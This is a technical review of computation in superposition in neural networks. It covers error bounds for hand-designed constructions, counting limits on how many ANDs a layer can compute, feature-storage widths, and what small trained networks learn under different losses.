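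The 2024 error calculation was correct for one layer but wrong for several, because it added up the interference from the k active small networks and left out the noise that inactive ones pass on. An inactive network picks up a little interference from its active neighbours, and its weights carry this into the next layer. There are many inactive networks, so the noise grows with depth in the same way as the noise from absent features. In August 2025, Apollo Research acknowledged that some of the mathematics was wrong but maintained that the main conclusions changed little.

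The repaired version, also from 2025, requires the neurons of an inactive small network to output exactly zero when the network's inputs are close enough to zero. A negative bias can ensure this. Any neuron in the large network that serves only inactive small networks then stays at zero, so noise can reach the next layer only through the small fraction of neurons that active networks use.

The repaired version also allocates neurons more carefully. It divides each large layer into w equal groups and puts the first neuron of every small network in the first group, the second in the second, and so on. Neurons of the same small network, which are often active together, therefore never share a large neuron. Each small neuron has S copies at evenly spaced positions in its group. A rule based on prime factors sets the spacings so that any two small networks overlap in at most one position per group.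 A read-off averages the S copies, so one other active network can shift it by at most 1/S of the active neuron's value. The allocation changes at every layer so that the same small networks don't repeatedly interfere with each other.

If the activations of each active network have a total squared size of about 1, an inactive network picks up noise with a variance of about kw/d. This does not accumulate, since the network's neurons return to zero at the next layer. An active network cannot block noise in this way without also blocking its own signal. It receives a fraction w/d of the noise variance from each of the T small networks, nearly all of them inactive, for a total of about

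T × (w/d) × (kw/d) = kTw²/d²

per layer. The variances add up, giving a typical error of about √((l − 1)kTw²/d²) after l layers. The first layer avoids this noise because the inputs can be written directly into the right neurons.

To keep the typical error small, T must be well below d²/(kw²), as the 2024 version concluded. If every small network has to work on every allowed input, the limit falls to about d²/(k²w²), up to a logarithmic factor.

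The largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, so training a network with one layer of computation does not test whether networks learn to suppress them. The calculation also suggests that each small network should use only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, since every neuron that carries its signal also lets in noise. The neurons can still be active often, because the pair ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is flat above 1 as well as below 0, so it can block small disturbances even when both neurons are on.

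### A numerical test with rotations

To test the repaired version, its designers set the weights of a network by hand. This network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 small networks of four neurons each, which would need 2,228 neurons without sharing. Each neuron in a small network had six copies in the large one.

Each small network was supposed to rotate its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle five times in a row if an indicator was 1, and to output zero if it was 0. A plain rotation would not have worked, because it preserves the length of any disturbance, so even a small one would persist. Two of the four neurons passed the indicator on through a step function, which is 0 for values up to 0.25 and 1 for values of 0.75 or more.

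Even these simple networks violated the calculation's assumption that the weights of different small networks are unrelated. All 557 processed the indicator with the same weights, so their errors could add up systematically. The designers dealt with this by embedding the average of the small networks' weights separately, with small negative weights to cancel the average interference.

The vectors had length 1, so always guessing zero would give an error of 1. With one small network active at a time, the average error stayed below 1 for the first four rotations, and the error for every one of the 557 networks stayed below 1 for the first two. With two active, every network's error stayed below 1 only for the first rotation. With three active, at least one network's error reached 1 on the first rotation for some input.

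The predictions were mostly accurate while the errors were small. The predicted mean squared error grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the error in the test grew faster because inactive small networks began to switch on. Each large neuron served about 13 small networks, and a single active network could shift the indicator of an inactive neighbour by 1/6 in the first layer. When such shifts add up to more than 0.25, the step function passes them on instead of removing them. The inactive network then produces output, which disturbs its neighbours and can switch some of them on too. The predictions leave out this cascade because they rest on the assumption that the noise never exceeds the threshold.

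Errors stayed under control when Tw²/d² was below about 0.004. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, this allows 250 small networks of width four, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. Sharing should allow more networks than that in larger layers, because the limit on T grows as d² while the number that fit without sharing grows as d. If the same threshold holds at 10,000 neurons, the layer could contain 25,000 small networks instead of 2,500.

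The indicators take only two values, so extra correction layers could keep them accurate. These layers would help with the rotated vectors only if the angles were restricted to a fixed set. The test was easier than a realistic case in one respect, because the same small networks stayed active from the first layer to the last. A designer could therefore store the indicators once and copy them forward. In a trained network, which circuits run in later layers probably depends on earlier results, so the network would have to keep computing new indicators from noisy activations.

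## How many features a layer can compute

In several of the constructions above, a layer's roughly d² weights limit how many chosen ANDs or small networks it can compute, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially with d. Adler and Shavit prove that this gap is unavoidable when a network's weights must be able to specify any list of ANDs.

### Counting the bits in the weights

Fix the design of a network, so that only its weights can change. Choose m′ pairs of input features, and assign the AND of each pair to one of m′ numbered outputs. Suppose that the design can carry out every such assignment, given suitable weights. The argument then has four steps:

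1. There are m′! orders in which to assign the same pairs to the outputs, and each order is a different function.
2. Take m′ test inputs, each with only the two members of one pair active. On each test input exactly one output is 1, and its number shows where that pair's AND went. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on all the test inputs and reconstruct the order.
3. Different orders therefore need different weights. Since B bits can take only 2ᴮ values, most orders need about log₂(m′!) bits or more, which is roughly m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44).
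4. With a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network holds a number of bits proportional to d². The width d must therefore be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

Computing a million ANDs requires about 18.5 million bits of weights. A single square matrix with 8 bits per weight would need about 1,520 neurons to hold those bits, or about 5,220 neurons for ten million ANDs. Storing features takes far fewer dimensions than computing them. If only one feature is active at a time, 222 dimensions are enough to read any of a million features with an error below 1/2, and 258 are enough for ten million.

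The result changes little if the network may make some mistakes, say on a tenth of the test inputs. Two orders that differ on only a few test inputs could then share the same weights, so Adler and Shavit count only a set of orders that differ from one another on more than a fifth of the inputs. The intended order is then always the closest match to the network's behaviour, as in an error-correcting code. At least (0.8m′)! orders remain, and the requirement for a million ANDs falls only to 14.5 million bits. The choice of test inputs matters because, if the list contains a small share of all possible pairs, most inputs with two active features make every output 0, and a network that always outputs 0 would be right on nearly all of them.

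The same bound applies to copying m superposed features into a new code in an arbitrary order, a task that involves no logic. The bound therefore comes from having to specify where each feature goes, not from the nonlinearity.

Much of that requirement can come from assigning each output a fixed position. With 1,000 input features and a list of 10,000 pairs, it takes about 71,000 bits to specify which pairs are on the list and another 118,000 to specify their order. A trained network probably doesn't need a fixed order, because training also adjusts the next layer, which can read each result wherever it is. Without a fixed order, the requirement still scales as m′ log m bits when the list is a small enough share of all pairs, but it drops to scaling as m′ when the list contains, say, half of them. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their main bound may overstate the difficulty of tasks in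 which the order doesn't matter.

### Why the universal AND layer needs fewer neurons

The random-subset layer appears to violate this bound. It can compute all 500 billion pairwise ANDs of a million features, with at most three active, using roughly 590,000 neurons. For an ordered list of that length, the counting argument gives a minimum of about 1.5 million neurons, again with one square matrix and 8 bits per weight.

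There is no contradiction, because the set of all pairs is fixed and the layer's weights do not have to encode which pairs to compute. A later component selects the ANDs it uses by reading them off. Each read-off vector has to specify one pair among 500 billion, which takes about 39 bits, but these vectors do not count toward the layer's width.

The inputs also differ, since each of the million features has its own coordinate. The input weights therefore form a table of a million by 590,000, which is larger than a square matrix of the layer's width. Adler and Shavit consider networks whose inputs and outputs both share d coordinates, and they give this difference as the reason the random-subset layer can do better than their bound. It can't be the only reason, because the version with superposed inputs needs about m^(2/3) neurons for about m²/2 ANDs, which is also below the bound. Accepting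 approximate answers doesn't explain the gap either, as Shi and colleagues point out, because a threshold turns any read-off with an error below 1/2 into an exact answer.

### Reading stored features with a linear map

The storage figures above assumed one active feature. With k active, the width needed depends on how a later layer reads the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features as a sum of directions from linear accessibility, which is the ability to recover the features' values with weighted sums.

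On the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of m if any recovery algorithm is allowed. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions. If one fixed read-off vector per feature has to work for every possible set of k active features, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

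The first half of the proof shows that if every overlap between two directions is below ε/k, then k active features can shift a reading by at most ε. For m features, random directions achieve this once the number of dimensions d is about 4k² ln m/ε². With a million features, 20 of them active, and an error below 1/2, d is about 88,000.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the read-off vectors can differ from the feature directions. Two features can have nearly parallel directions and still be readable, as long as each read-off vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues consider the m × m table of how strongly each read-off vector responds to each feature. Everything passes through d numbers, so this table has rank at most d. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with values near 1 on the diagonal and very small values elsewhere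 must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, and activating those k produces an error above ε.

This limit holds even if the features are Boolean and each has its own threshold or ReLU. It therefore also applies to the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, which computes its latents this way. However, the limit is for the worst possible set of active features, and the high-probability bound mentioned earlier grows only in proportion to k.

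### Reading every pairwise AND from one vector

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a stored vector must be for threshold units to read all pairwise ANDs from it. As before, the directions and the active set are random, and each AND has its own unit, which compares the sum of two readings with a threshold.

They consider two standards of success as k and m grow. The first requires the expected number of wrong outputs per input to tend to zero, and the second requires the probability of any wrong output to tend to zero. The second is easier to meet, because a rare input that produces a huge number of errors raises the expected number but hardly affects the probability.

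The widths follow from the largest interference likely to occur. Each reading has interference of typical size σ = √(k/d). Among the k active features the largest is about λ₁σ, and among the m − k inactive ones it is about λ₀σ, where

λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)).

For a million features with 20 active, λ₁ is 2.448 and λ₀ is 5.257.

With a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the correct totals of 1 and 2, the main risk of error comes from pairs with one active member. Their total should be 1, so interference below 0.5 causes no error. The worst such pair combines the highest active reading with the highest inactive one. Avoiding any error therefore requires σ(λ₁ + λ₀) < 0.5, or d > 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

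The expected number of errors depends on all k(m − k) such pairs, each with interference of typical size √2σ. This number becomes small when √2σ·√(2 ln(k(m − k))) < 0.5, or d > 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²). This width is larger because the pairs share features, so if one active feature has an unusually high reading, many of its pairs can fail on the same input.

A threshold somewhat above 1.5 reduces both widths, for the reason given earlier. In this example, the best threshold is about 1.61 for avoiding any error and about 1.63 for limiting the expected number of errors.

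| Threshold | Expected number of errors tends to zero | Probability of any error tends to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) = 5,380 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² = 4,748 |
| Best choice | 2k(√2λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² = 3,430 | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² = 3,175 |

The choice of threshold changes the width by about a third, and the choice of standard changes it by only 7 to 12%. The simpler formulas given earlier for avoiding errors, 8k log m and 2k log m, would give about 2,210 and 553 dimensions. These widths are much too small here because the formulas are accurate only when log k is negligible compared with log m.

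Even the full formulas are exact only in the limit, and with 20 active features the transition is gradual. At 4,748 dimensions and a threshold of 1.5, the distribution of the readings implies about 1.1 wrong outputs per input on average, but only about 8% of inputs produce any. At 5,380 dimensions the average falls to about 0.16.

The two standards can differ enormously in larger cases. Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, far more than any real network has. At one width, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, although the expected number of wrong outputs was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. An average over outputs can mislead in the opposite direction. With 1,024⁴ features, 85% of trials at one width had at least one wrong output, although the expected fraction of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹. A very low average error is therefore weak evidence that a layer gets all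 its ANDs right on a typical input.

These widths cover only the stored vector. Reading all 500 billion ANDs would take 500 billion threshold units, so the arrangement saves dimensions but not neurons. Storing the results in another vector would also require that vector to be much wider. Twenty active features make 190 ANDs true, and the same analysis gives a width of k(λ₁ + λ₀)² for reading individual features. That width is about 1,190 for the original million features with 20 active, but about 21,000 for 500 billion ANDs with 190 active.

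The widths also depend on the random linear code. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that needs only 2k numbers, or 40 in this example. The features are numbered from 1 to m, and the code consists of the coefficients of the polynomial p(y) = ∏(y − l)², where l runs over the active features, leaving out the leading coefficient, which is always 1. The polynomial is zero at every active feature and at least 1 at every inactive one, so features i and j are both active exactly when p(i) + p(j) = 0. This sum is a linear function of the coefficients, so one threshold unit can test whether it is zero. However, the coefficients can have more than 200 digits, which no practical network could represent.

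### Comparing the published widths

The published widths measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. In the table below, k is fixed unless it appears in the formula, and the formulas omit constant factors.

| Source | Task | Width | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Read m stored features | k² log m is enough | Works for every active set; one read-off vector per feature |
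| Li and colleagues | Read all pairwise ANDs of m stored features | k log m | Random active set; one threshold unit per AND |
| Hänni and colleagues | Make all pairwise ANDs of m features available | log⁸ m is enough | Each input has its own coordinate; read-offs not counted |
| Hänni and colleagues | The same, with superposed inputs | m^(2/3) or √m (the paper gives both) | Read-offs not counted |
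| Adler and Shavit | Compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs | At least √(m′ log m′); √m′ log m′ is enough | Two active inputs; fixed depth and precision |

The first two rows give the dimension of a stored vector, and the others give the number of neurons. Only the last row includes a lower bound on the neurons needed for computation.

### What the widths imply for language models

The counting argument suggests a rough scale for what one layer can compute, though none of these results gives the number of features in a language model. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of 8-bit weights holds 800 million bits, enough to specify an arbitrary ordered list of about 34 million ANDs. A real layer could compute more if its features followed a regular pattern that takes fewer bits to specify. It could also compute far fewer, since its weights may encode much else and training may not find an efficient arrangement.

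Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend their bound to language models. Suppose we train the same architecture on different random shuffles of a text of r words. If sufficiently different shuffles always led to substantially different models, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. Adler and Shavit do not prove that the models would differ this way, and it seems doubtful. Shuffling leaves word frequencies unchanged and destroys most other patterns, so models trained on different shuffles might be nearly the same unless they memorised the text.

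The number of features m that a layer can store depends heavily on k, the number active at once. At a fixed width d, the largest possible m grows exponentially with d/k, so doubling k roughly reduces m to its square root, for example from a trillion to a million. Nobody can read k directly from a model's activations, and the L0 of a sparse autoencoder is a doubtful substitute because the experimenter often sets it.

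Other features active in the same vector also increase the width needed. If 60 are active alongside the 20 that the ANDs use, the interference has four times the variance and all four widths in the worked example quadruple. The smallest rises from 3,175 to 12,700 dimensions. Even if a vector stores billions of readable features, the next layer does not read them all separately because, as Garg and colleagues note, each of its neurons takes only one weighted sum.

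Trained models may also arrange their directions less favourably than random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. Even with the best linear read-offs, all 40 had more average squared interference than a same-shaped matrix of random directions, by up to about 20%. The number of active features at which some feature is certain to be unreadable by any linear rule was also 4 to 40 lower than for random directions.

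The excess does not seem to come from how sparse autoencoders are trained. When Borobia and colleagues trained them the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a language model, the result was close to random directions in all ten layers they compared. But the failures are guaranteed only for the worst combination of active features, not for typical text, and the directions a sparse autoencoder learns may not be the ones the model uses.

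## What small networks learn when trained on these tasks

The constructions so far use weights that their designers chose. Researchers have tested whether gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, finds anything similar. They mostly used networks with a single hidden layer, small enough to inspect weight by weight. Several of these networks share neurons among many functions, though often in a different way from the theory. One network that seemed to be an example had a low loss for another reason.

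### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues trained the earliest of these networks in 2022. Its input was a list of features, mostly zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and it had to output the absolute value of each:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons if features don't share neurons. With 3 features and 6 neurons, the network learned this arrangement.

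The main experiment used 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons served several features, and at 0.1% all of them did. At frequencies between these extremes, the same network contained both single-feature and shared neurons, and the most important features tended to have neurons to themselves.

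Elhage and colleagues worked out that some of the shared neurons limit interference by sending nearly all of it from one feature to the other's output, where one extra neuron can suppress it. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. When B is −1, the neuron outputs 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. When A is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but 4 to B's. A second neuron that responds to A then pushes B's output below zero, and the final ReLU removes the negative value.

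The experiment shows that training can produce shared neurons when features are sparse enough, but it is a weak test of how many functions 40 neurons can compute well. Each feature counted 20% less in the loss than the one before it, so the first 20 features had about 99% of the total weight.

### Universal AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the universal AND task. The standard version had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, each with its own coordinate and exactly three active at a time. A second, linear layer learned to read all 4,950 ANDs from the neurons. The loss was the root-mean-square error, weighted so that pairs with two, one and no active inputs had equal total weight. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

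The learned layer had no zero weights, whereas most of a neuron's weights are zero in the random-subset construction. Each neuron's weights took two values, typically about 0.1 on three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 on the rest, with no visible pattern in which input got which. Every neuron therefore contributes to the read-off of every AND.

To read the AND of inputs x and y, sort the neurons into four groups by the weights they give to those two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the neurons in each group output the following:

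| x, y | 0.1 on both | 0.1 on x, −0.25 on y | −0.25 on x, 0.1 on y | −0.25 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the averages of the first and last groups, subtracting the averages of the two middle groups, and multiplying by 4 gives 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last, which is the AND. The read-off weights that Newgas found in the trained networks closely match this combination. Other combinations of the same four groups give any other function of two inputs, including XOR.

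Other active inputs add noise to every neuron, but for false pairs this noise cancels on average. If y is absent, a neuron's weight on y makes no difference, so the first two groups have the same average output, and so do the last two. In the random-subset layer, the noise does not cancel. With the weights above, three active inputs and 1,000 neurons, the read-off averages 1.05 for true pairs and 0 for false ones. The typical error for a false pair is 0.06 if one member is active and 0.12 if neither is. A random-subset layer of the same size with p = 0.1 has about ten neurons per pair. Its read-off for a false pair is about 0.2 ± 0.13 if one member is active, which is a larger error, and 0.03 ± 0.05 if neither is, which is a smaller one.

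Newgas argues that the dense circuit is also better asymptotically. By an approximate calculation, the variance of its read-offs is of order k²/d, compared with k/(√d log²m) for the random-subset layer, so the dense circuit has lower variance when k grows more slowly than √d/log²m. This is weak evidence about the trained networks, which have 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. At that size, the sparse layer's theoretical connection probability, log²m/√d, is 0.67 with natural logarithms, which is not sparse, and above 1 with base 2, which is impossible.

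The weighting in the loss matters more. On each input, 4,656 of the 4,950 pairs have neither member active, and the read-offs above give these pairs a total squared error of about 63. Answering "false" for every pair would give a total squared error of only 3. Under an unweighted loss, the circuit would therefore do about twenty times worse than always answering "false", unless the read-offs shrank almost to zero. Newgas justifies the weighting by arguing that a real network would read only the ANDs it needs.

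The trained network kept the dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give every AND its own, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. Weight decay probably contributes, since it favours many small weights over a few large ones. The exact first-layer weights also matter little. When Newgas froze them at random values and trained only the read-offs, the read-offs had a similar pattern and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. The learned circuit is thus closer to Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random weights than to their random-subset construction.

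The circuit depends on sparsity. With ten or more of the 100 inputs active, training began to favour cruder solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks learned roughly 0.4(x + y), which involves no AND, and in others the first layer stayed at its initial values.

### The dispute over compressed computation

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a simpler task to test a method for decomposing networks. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, and it had to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A fixed random matrix first embedded each input as a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carried the resulting vector past the neurons, so they only had to supply the ReLU(x) part.

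If each of the 50 neurons computes one function and the other 50 functions are ignored, the average squared error is 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

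Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits up a network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up its activations. It looks for a set of components, each the same shape as the full set of weights, that meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the network's actual weights.
- Only a few are needed on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the most influential ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest.
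- Each component is simple. A penalty favours weight matrices of low rank, which respond to only a few directions in their input.

Ideally each component would then be one mechanism, such as the weights that compute ReLU for a single input. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model of storage, APD recovered weights for each feature that pointed in almost exactly the right direction (average cosine similarity above 0.99) but were 7–11% too small. In the 50-neuron network, it found a component for each of the 100 inputs, using the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues tested these components by deleting half of them at a time. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply if they were deleted. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.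 APD needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, and its designers considered it suitable only for toy models.

Later in 2025, a team supervised by Stefan Heimersheim, one of the toy model's designers, traced the model's low loss to its residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, so the residual connection adds a little of every other input to each output. To correct for this, the neurons have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs. The team trained a plain one-layer network on this target with different choices of M. Without the mixing term, the loss never fell below 0.083. As the term grew from zero, the loss fell almost in proportion, but it rose again when the term became large. The team also trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it. The loss immediately jumped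 to 0.083 or higher, so the low loss depended on having the mixing term in the target, and the term had not merely helped training find a good solution to the original task.

When only one input is active at a time, no way of sharing the 50 neurons gives a lower total squared error than computing half of the 100 functions perfectly and dropping the rest. Suppose we set each input to 1 in turn and arrange the network's outputs in a 100 × 100 table. The correct table for ReLU has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every output is a weighted sum of the same 50 neurons, so the network's table has rank at most 50, which means its total squared error is at least 50. Computing half the functions perfectly and outputting zero for the rest gives an error of exactly 50.

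The mixing term makes the target table larger in some directions than in others. The network can then reproduce the 50 largest directions and drop the others, which adds less loss because they are smaller. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the minimum loss from 0.083 to roughly 0.05. Heimersheim's team found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 largest directions, though they did not fully reverse-engineer the solution.

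APD's components still match the weights of the network they came from. But the experiment no longer shows that APD can separate computations in superposition, because that network probably didn't compute in superposition.

### Sparse codes under other losses

Lucius Bushnaq, another of the toy model's designers, suggested using a loss that punishes large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried this after removing the residual connection. Their network had 50 neurons without biases and had to output ReLU(x) for 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time. When trained on squared error, it computed half the functions and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also produced solutions that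 handled every input.

In the fourth-power network, each input has large positive weights, around 0.34, on a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and slightly negative weights on the others. The sets are spread evenly across the neurons, with each neuron belonging to 10 to 12 of them. Each set acts as a code for its input. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's code. The largest output was then always the one for the second input.

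The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. As a result, given the codes, three numbers are enough to approximate the network: one weight for neurons in the code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network built this way has a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained one. The choice of codes hardly matters as long as they overlap little and evenly. Designed codes of five neurons each reached 1.12 times the trained loss, while random codes not chosen to reduce overlap reached 1.9 times. The remaining gap between the trained network and the low-overlap versions comes from variations in the individual weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain only in part.

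Networks that do not share neurons have much higher losses. Computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gives a loss 28 times as high, and adding a constant to the ignored outputs reduces this to 26 times. A random network has 56 times the loss. These ratios compare fourth powers of the errors, so a loss 28 times as high corresponds to errors only about 2.3 times as large.

The shared solution also has a higher squared error than the one it replaces. For positive inputs, the trained network's outputs average only 0.81 times the correct value, which limits the interference with other outputs. The 100 × 100 table has a rank of 50 and an average diagonal of 0.81, so its total squared error is at least 69, compared with 50 for dropping half the functions. Nearly all of this error comes from small false signals in outputs that should be zero, typically 0.08 or more when an input is 1. A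 later threshold could remove signals of that size, but no later step could recover functions that the network had dropped.

This solution resembles the sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues much more than the dense AND circuit does, although the task uses continuous values instead of Boolean ones. The network learned the same kind of code when the inputs were random directions in 1,000 dimensions, so the solution does not depend on each input having its own coordinate. A version with ten times as many inputs and neurons, whose inputs were in superposition in 500 dimensions, also handled all its inputs about equally well, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only how evenly its errors were distributed, not its mechanism.

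Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found similar codes with a different task and loss. The network received a mixture of a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. It had to assign equal probability to each token in the mixture, whatever its proportion, and none to the rest. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

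A Bloom filter is a compact way of storing a set. Each item is assigned a few positions in a row of bits, and adding the item switches those bits on. An item counts as present if all its bits are on. The filter never misses an item, but it sometimes reports an absent one because other items have switched on all its bits. In the trained network, each token had large positive weights on its own small set of neurons, and the output weights picked out exactly the same sets. Where the sets of several active tokens overlapped, the hidden layer reduced the sum to roughly the level of a single token, much like the rounding layers in the theory. The errors also resembled those of a Bloom filter. On most inputs the probabilities were nearly correct, but on a few an absent token received as much probability as each active one. Gibson does not have a full explanation of why the probabilities are so nearly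 equal.

### Networks with a single yes-or-no output

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for the output channels that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand. They trained a network with 16 neurons on 16 inputs, divided into 8 pairs, to output whether both members of any pair were true. The network learned similar channels, but with less regular weights. Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two members of a pair had nearly identical input weights. Each pair had positive weights on a different set of neurons, but the sets could overlap, as when one pair used six neurons and another used four, with two in common. The biases of these neurons were negative, so a neuron fired strongly only when both members of a pair were true.

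The neurons with negative output weights had no counterpart in the design. They tended to give the two members of a pair opposite weights, which cancel if both are present. If only one is present, some of these neurons fire and make a positive answer less likely. With enough training data, Adler and colleagues could recover nearly all the pairs from the input weights alone, by matching each input with the one whose weights had the most similar pattern of magnitudes.

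Sixteen neurons were more than enough to give each pair its own neuron, so sharing was again unnecessary. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to find solutions with overlapping codes because there are many more of them than solutions without overlap.

They also tested how many ANDs such a network can compute, using 32 inputs, groups of four inputs instead of pairs, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In each case errors began when the number of groups reached about the number of neurons. A count of the weights explains this. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and each of those has positive weights on about 16 inputs, enough for four groups. A network with d neurons therefore has room for about 2d single-neuron codes, so when there are as many groups as neurons, each group has only two neurons with the right pattern.

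As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, these networks therefore did not really compute in superposition. In the designed construction, the number of ANDs can grow almost as d². But the test was hard in ways the theory excludes. Four to six of the 32 inputs were true at a time, which is not very sparse, and every negative example had three true inputs from some group. Networks trained on pairs computed many more ANDs.

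A 2026 experiment on memorising names shows how a trained network can combine a shared code with a shortcut. The network received a first name and a last name and had to output whether together they named one of eight famous athletes. Two researchers first designed a solution with six neurons. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete has a different set of three neurons. A neuron fires when both names belong to athletes on its list, and the output is positive if at least three neurons fire. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, while the false combination "Peyton Ruth" activates only two. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 64 athletes would need 12 neurons.

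In a six-neuron network trained on the same task, a couple of neurons worked roughly as designed. Others used subtraction. Each first name has a number, such as 2 for Peyton, and the matching last name has its negative. A correct pair adds to zero, and any other pair leaves a positive or negative remainder. Two ReLU neurons, one for each sign, detect the remainder and count against the name. In principle, these two neurons alone can recognise any number of pairs, as long as no name appears in more than one pair and the weights are precise enough to keep the numbers distinct.

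A later layer can read from the subtractive neurons whether a pair is famous, but not which athlete it is. By the read-off standard, these neurons do not compute the individual ANDs, so this part of the solution is not computation in superposition. The neurons that Adler and colleagues found with opposite weights on the members of a pair work in much the same way. Both tasks require only a single yes-or-no answer, so a network can succeed without representing each AND separately. Correct answers on such a task are therefore poor evidence of computation in superposition unless someone also examines the weights.

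### Which conditions led to shared neurons

The solutions differed mainly with the loss and with what happens to the neurons' weighted sums before the loss is calculated.

| Task | Size | Loss | Output stage | Learned solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 100 functions, 40 neurons | Squared error | ReLU | Neurons shared when features are sparse |
| All pairwise ANDs | 4,950 functions, 1,000 neurons | Root-mean-square error, with true pairs given extra weight | Linear | Every neuron contributes to every AND |
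| ReLU of each input | 100 functions, 50 neurons | Squared error | Linear | Half the functions computed, half dropped |
| ReLU of each input | 100 functions, 50 neurons | Fourth power of error | Linear | Codes of 5–7 neurons |
| Identifying the tokens in a mixture | Many more tokens than dimensions | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Softmax | Sparse codes resembling a Bloom filter |
| Whether any pair is true | 8 ANDs, 16 neurons | Cross-entropy | One sigmoid output | Overlapping channels, plus neurons that count against |

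Plain squared error with a linear output is the only combination in the table that produced no sharing, as the rank argument predicts. Sharing produces many small false signals, and a hundred errors of 0.1 add as much to squared error as one error of 1. In the other cases, the small errors mattered less. The final ReLU in the absolute-value network can remove them, as can a softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities and makes the low ones negligible. A fourth-power loss gives small errors very little weight, and extra weight on true pairs makes errors on false ones matter less. Squared error at a single linear layer is therefore a poor model of a layer whose output passes through further nonlinearities.

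Sparsity was necessary in the two experiments that varied it on tasks with more functions than neurons. The absolute-value network began to share neurons when features were active about 10% of the time, and the AND circuit began to fail when about 10% of the inputs were active. These thresholds probably depend on network size and the loss, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

The theory did not predict which kind of code would appear. The AND networks used dense codes and the fourth-power network used sparse ones, but the experiments differed in task, loss, weight decay and the number of neurons per input, and nobody has varied these separately. Trained weights can also be more efficient than hand-designed ones. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Hazy Research, 2026) constructs layers that store F facts using on the order of F log F weights. This is the best possible scaling, but trained networks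 are still 6 to 10 times more efficient.

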